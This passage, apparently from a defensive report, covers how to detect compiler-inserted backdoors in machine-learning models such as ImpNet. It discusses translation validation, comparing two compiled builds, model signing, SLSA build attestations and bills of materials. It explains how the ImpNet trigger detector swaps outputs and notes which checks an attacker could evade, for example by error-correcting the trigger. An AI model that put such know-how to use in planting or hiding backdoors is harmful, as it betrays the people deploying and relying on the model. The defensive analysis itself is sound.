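Translation validation can expose ImpNet even when nobody knows the trigger. After each compilation, a separate program, the validator, tries to prove that the compiled model behaves the same as the original. ImpNet replaces f(x) with (1 − d(x)) · f(x) + d(x) · m, and the two are equal for every input only if the detector d(x) never outputs 1, so the proof fails. The validator might even find the trigger by producing an input on which the two versions differ. The customer has to trust the validator instead of the compiler.

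Only partial verification exists for deep learning compilers. In 2022, Bang and colleagues built a validator for MLIR, a framework that many of these compilers use, and checked high-level transformations of three small models, which they had to split into pieces. TensorRight, from 2025, proves that individual rewriting rules are correct and covered 115 of 175 rules from Google's XLA compiler. Such proofs wouldn't expose the ImpNet backdoor, because a malicious compiler can apply every rule correctly and then make a change that no rule covers.

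A formally verified compiler, such as CompCert for the C language, goes further because it comes with a proof that it translates every program correctly. Clifford and colleagues caution that the tools used to check such proofs need checking themselves, and that a correct compiler can still weaken security. For instance, it can delete an instruction that wipes a password from memory because the program never uses the result. For backdoors, the more serious gap is again rounding, which a proof of correct logic doesn't cover.

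### Running two builds side by side

A customer who can't verify a compiler can compile the same model with two unrelated compilers, give every input to both programs and compare the answers.

This would catch ImpNet whenever someone triggered it. In the earlier example of a filter for harmful text, the infected program gives a threatening message a score of 0.02 and the other program gives it 0.97. Clean compilers change a classifier's scores far less than that, so an alarm set at a difference of 0.01 would rarely go off by mistake. Comparing only the final answers works less well, because two clean builds can disagree on an input that lies between two classes. With a model that writes text, the customer should compare the probabilities that the two programs give each possible next word after the same preceding text. Otherwise, a near-tie between two words can lead two clean programs to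 write different text from that point on.

The check that Clifford and colleagues proposed runs one program on an input and a noisy copy, and it depends on the noise breaking the trigger. Checking with two compilers doesn't, so an attacker wouldn't benefit from adding an error-correcting code to the trigger. The attacker would have to infect both compilers, or a component that both use, such as LLVM, which generates the machine code for many compilers.

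Using two compilers adds software that must be trusted. But an attacker who has infected only one of them can cause disagreements but not control the answer, provided the small comparison program is clean and separate from both.

Comparing the outputs of two compiled builds may not reveal a backdoor that non-malicious compilers activate. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* reports that its attack carries over between compilers, so both builds might give the same wrong answer. Comparing one build with the uncompiled model solves this, because the trigger has no effect on the uncompiled model. Neither comparison reveals a backdoor in the weights or the architecture, because both versions of the model contain it.

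Running two builds takes at least twice the computing per answer, and more if one of them is the slower, uncompiled model. A company could save money by rechecking a random 5% of its inputs afterwards. It would then have a 5% chance of catching an attacker who used the trigger once and a 64% chance of catching one who used it 20 times, though the damage might already be done. The company also has to decide what to do when the builds disagree, because the comparison doesn't show which one is wrong. Refusing to answer is the safe choice for a filter but not for a self-driving car.

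### What a signature proves

The file can still change between the supplier and the customer. To sign a model, the supplier computes a hash of every file and signs the list of hashes with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key approved exactly these bytes.

In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. The tool can use Sigstore, a free service that lets developers sign without having to guard a long-lived key. The developer logs in with an existing account, receives a certificate valid for a few minutes, and signs. A public log records the signature, so a developer can notice if someone else signs in their name. In 2025 Nvidia began signing the models it publishes in its catalog, and Google was working on support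 for signing on its Kaggle hub. Hugging Face lets users sign their changes to a model, so others can identify who uploaded a version.

Signatures reveal whether a copy was altered on the way to the customer, such as a model with Lazarus's edited neurons or a compiled file with an added trigger detector. They also make it safer to compare a model with its original, because the customer can check that the original is genuine. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft recommends this comparison before deployment and after every update. Checking the signature when loading the file doesn't protect against Subnet Replacement, which changes the weights later through the operating system.

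A signature doesn't help if the backdoor was inserted before signing. A developer whose compiler contains ImpNet unknowingly signs the infected model, and the signature is valid. As Clifford and colleagues put it, "you have to trust their whole supply chain too". The signer may also be the attacker. In 2024 a maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression program found on most Linux systems, hid a backdoor in two releases and signed both.

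### Attestations and bills of materials

Quantizing or compiling a model produces a new file that the developer's signature doesn't cover. A build attestation closes this gap with a signed statement that a particular system produced the file from particular inputs by the listed steps, identifying each file by its hash. The SLSA framework (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines levels of assurance. Level 1 requires only that the statement exist. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign it, and level 3 requires that service to prevent the people who start a build from forging it.

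A bill of materials is an inventory of the datasets, base models and software in a product. Of the two main formats for software inventories, CycloneDX has included machine learning since 2023 and SPDX since 2024. If someone discovers that one version of a compiler was infected, its users can check the inventory to find out within minutes which of their models are affected. The inventory doesn't detect infections by itself.

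| Record | Backdoors it can expose | Who must still be trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Changes made after signing | The signer, and everything the signer used |
| Build attestation | Use of undeclared inputs or an unofficial build | The build service, and the authors of the declared inputs |
| Bill of materials | Known bad datasets, models or tools | The supplier who wrote the list |

An attestation can accurately record how software was built even if the software is malicious. In December 2024, attackers got a cryptocurrency miner into Ultralytics, a popular library for the YOLO object-detection models, by tampering with stored files that its official build process reused. That process then built the infected releases and generated attestations for them. Investigators later used the attestations to help work out how the attackers had got in, but people who installed the library got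 no warning from them.

Attestations are most useful when someone else can repeat the step they describe. If a supplier declares the hashes of the original weights and the compiler, along with every setting, an outsider with the same files can recompile the model and compare the result with the delivered file. The outsider then doesn't have to trust the build service, because the two files would differ if the attestation were false.
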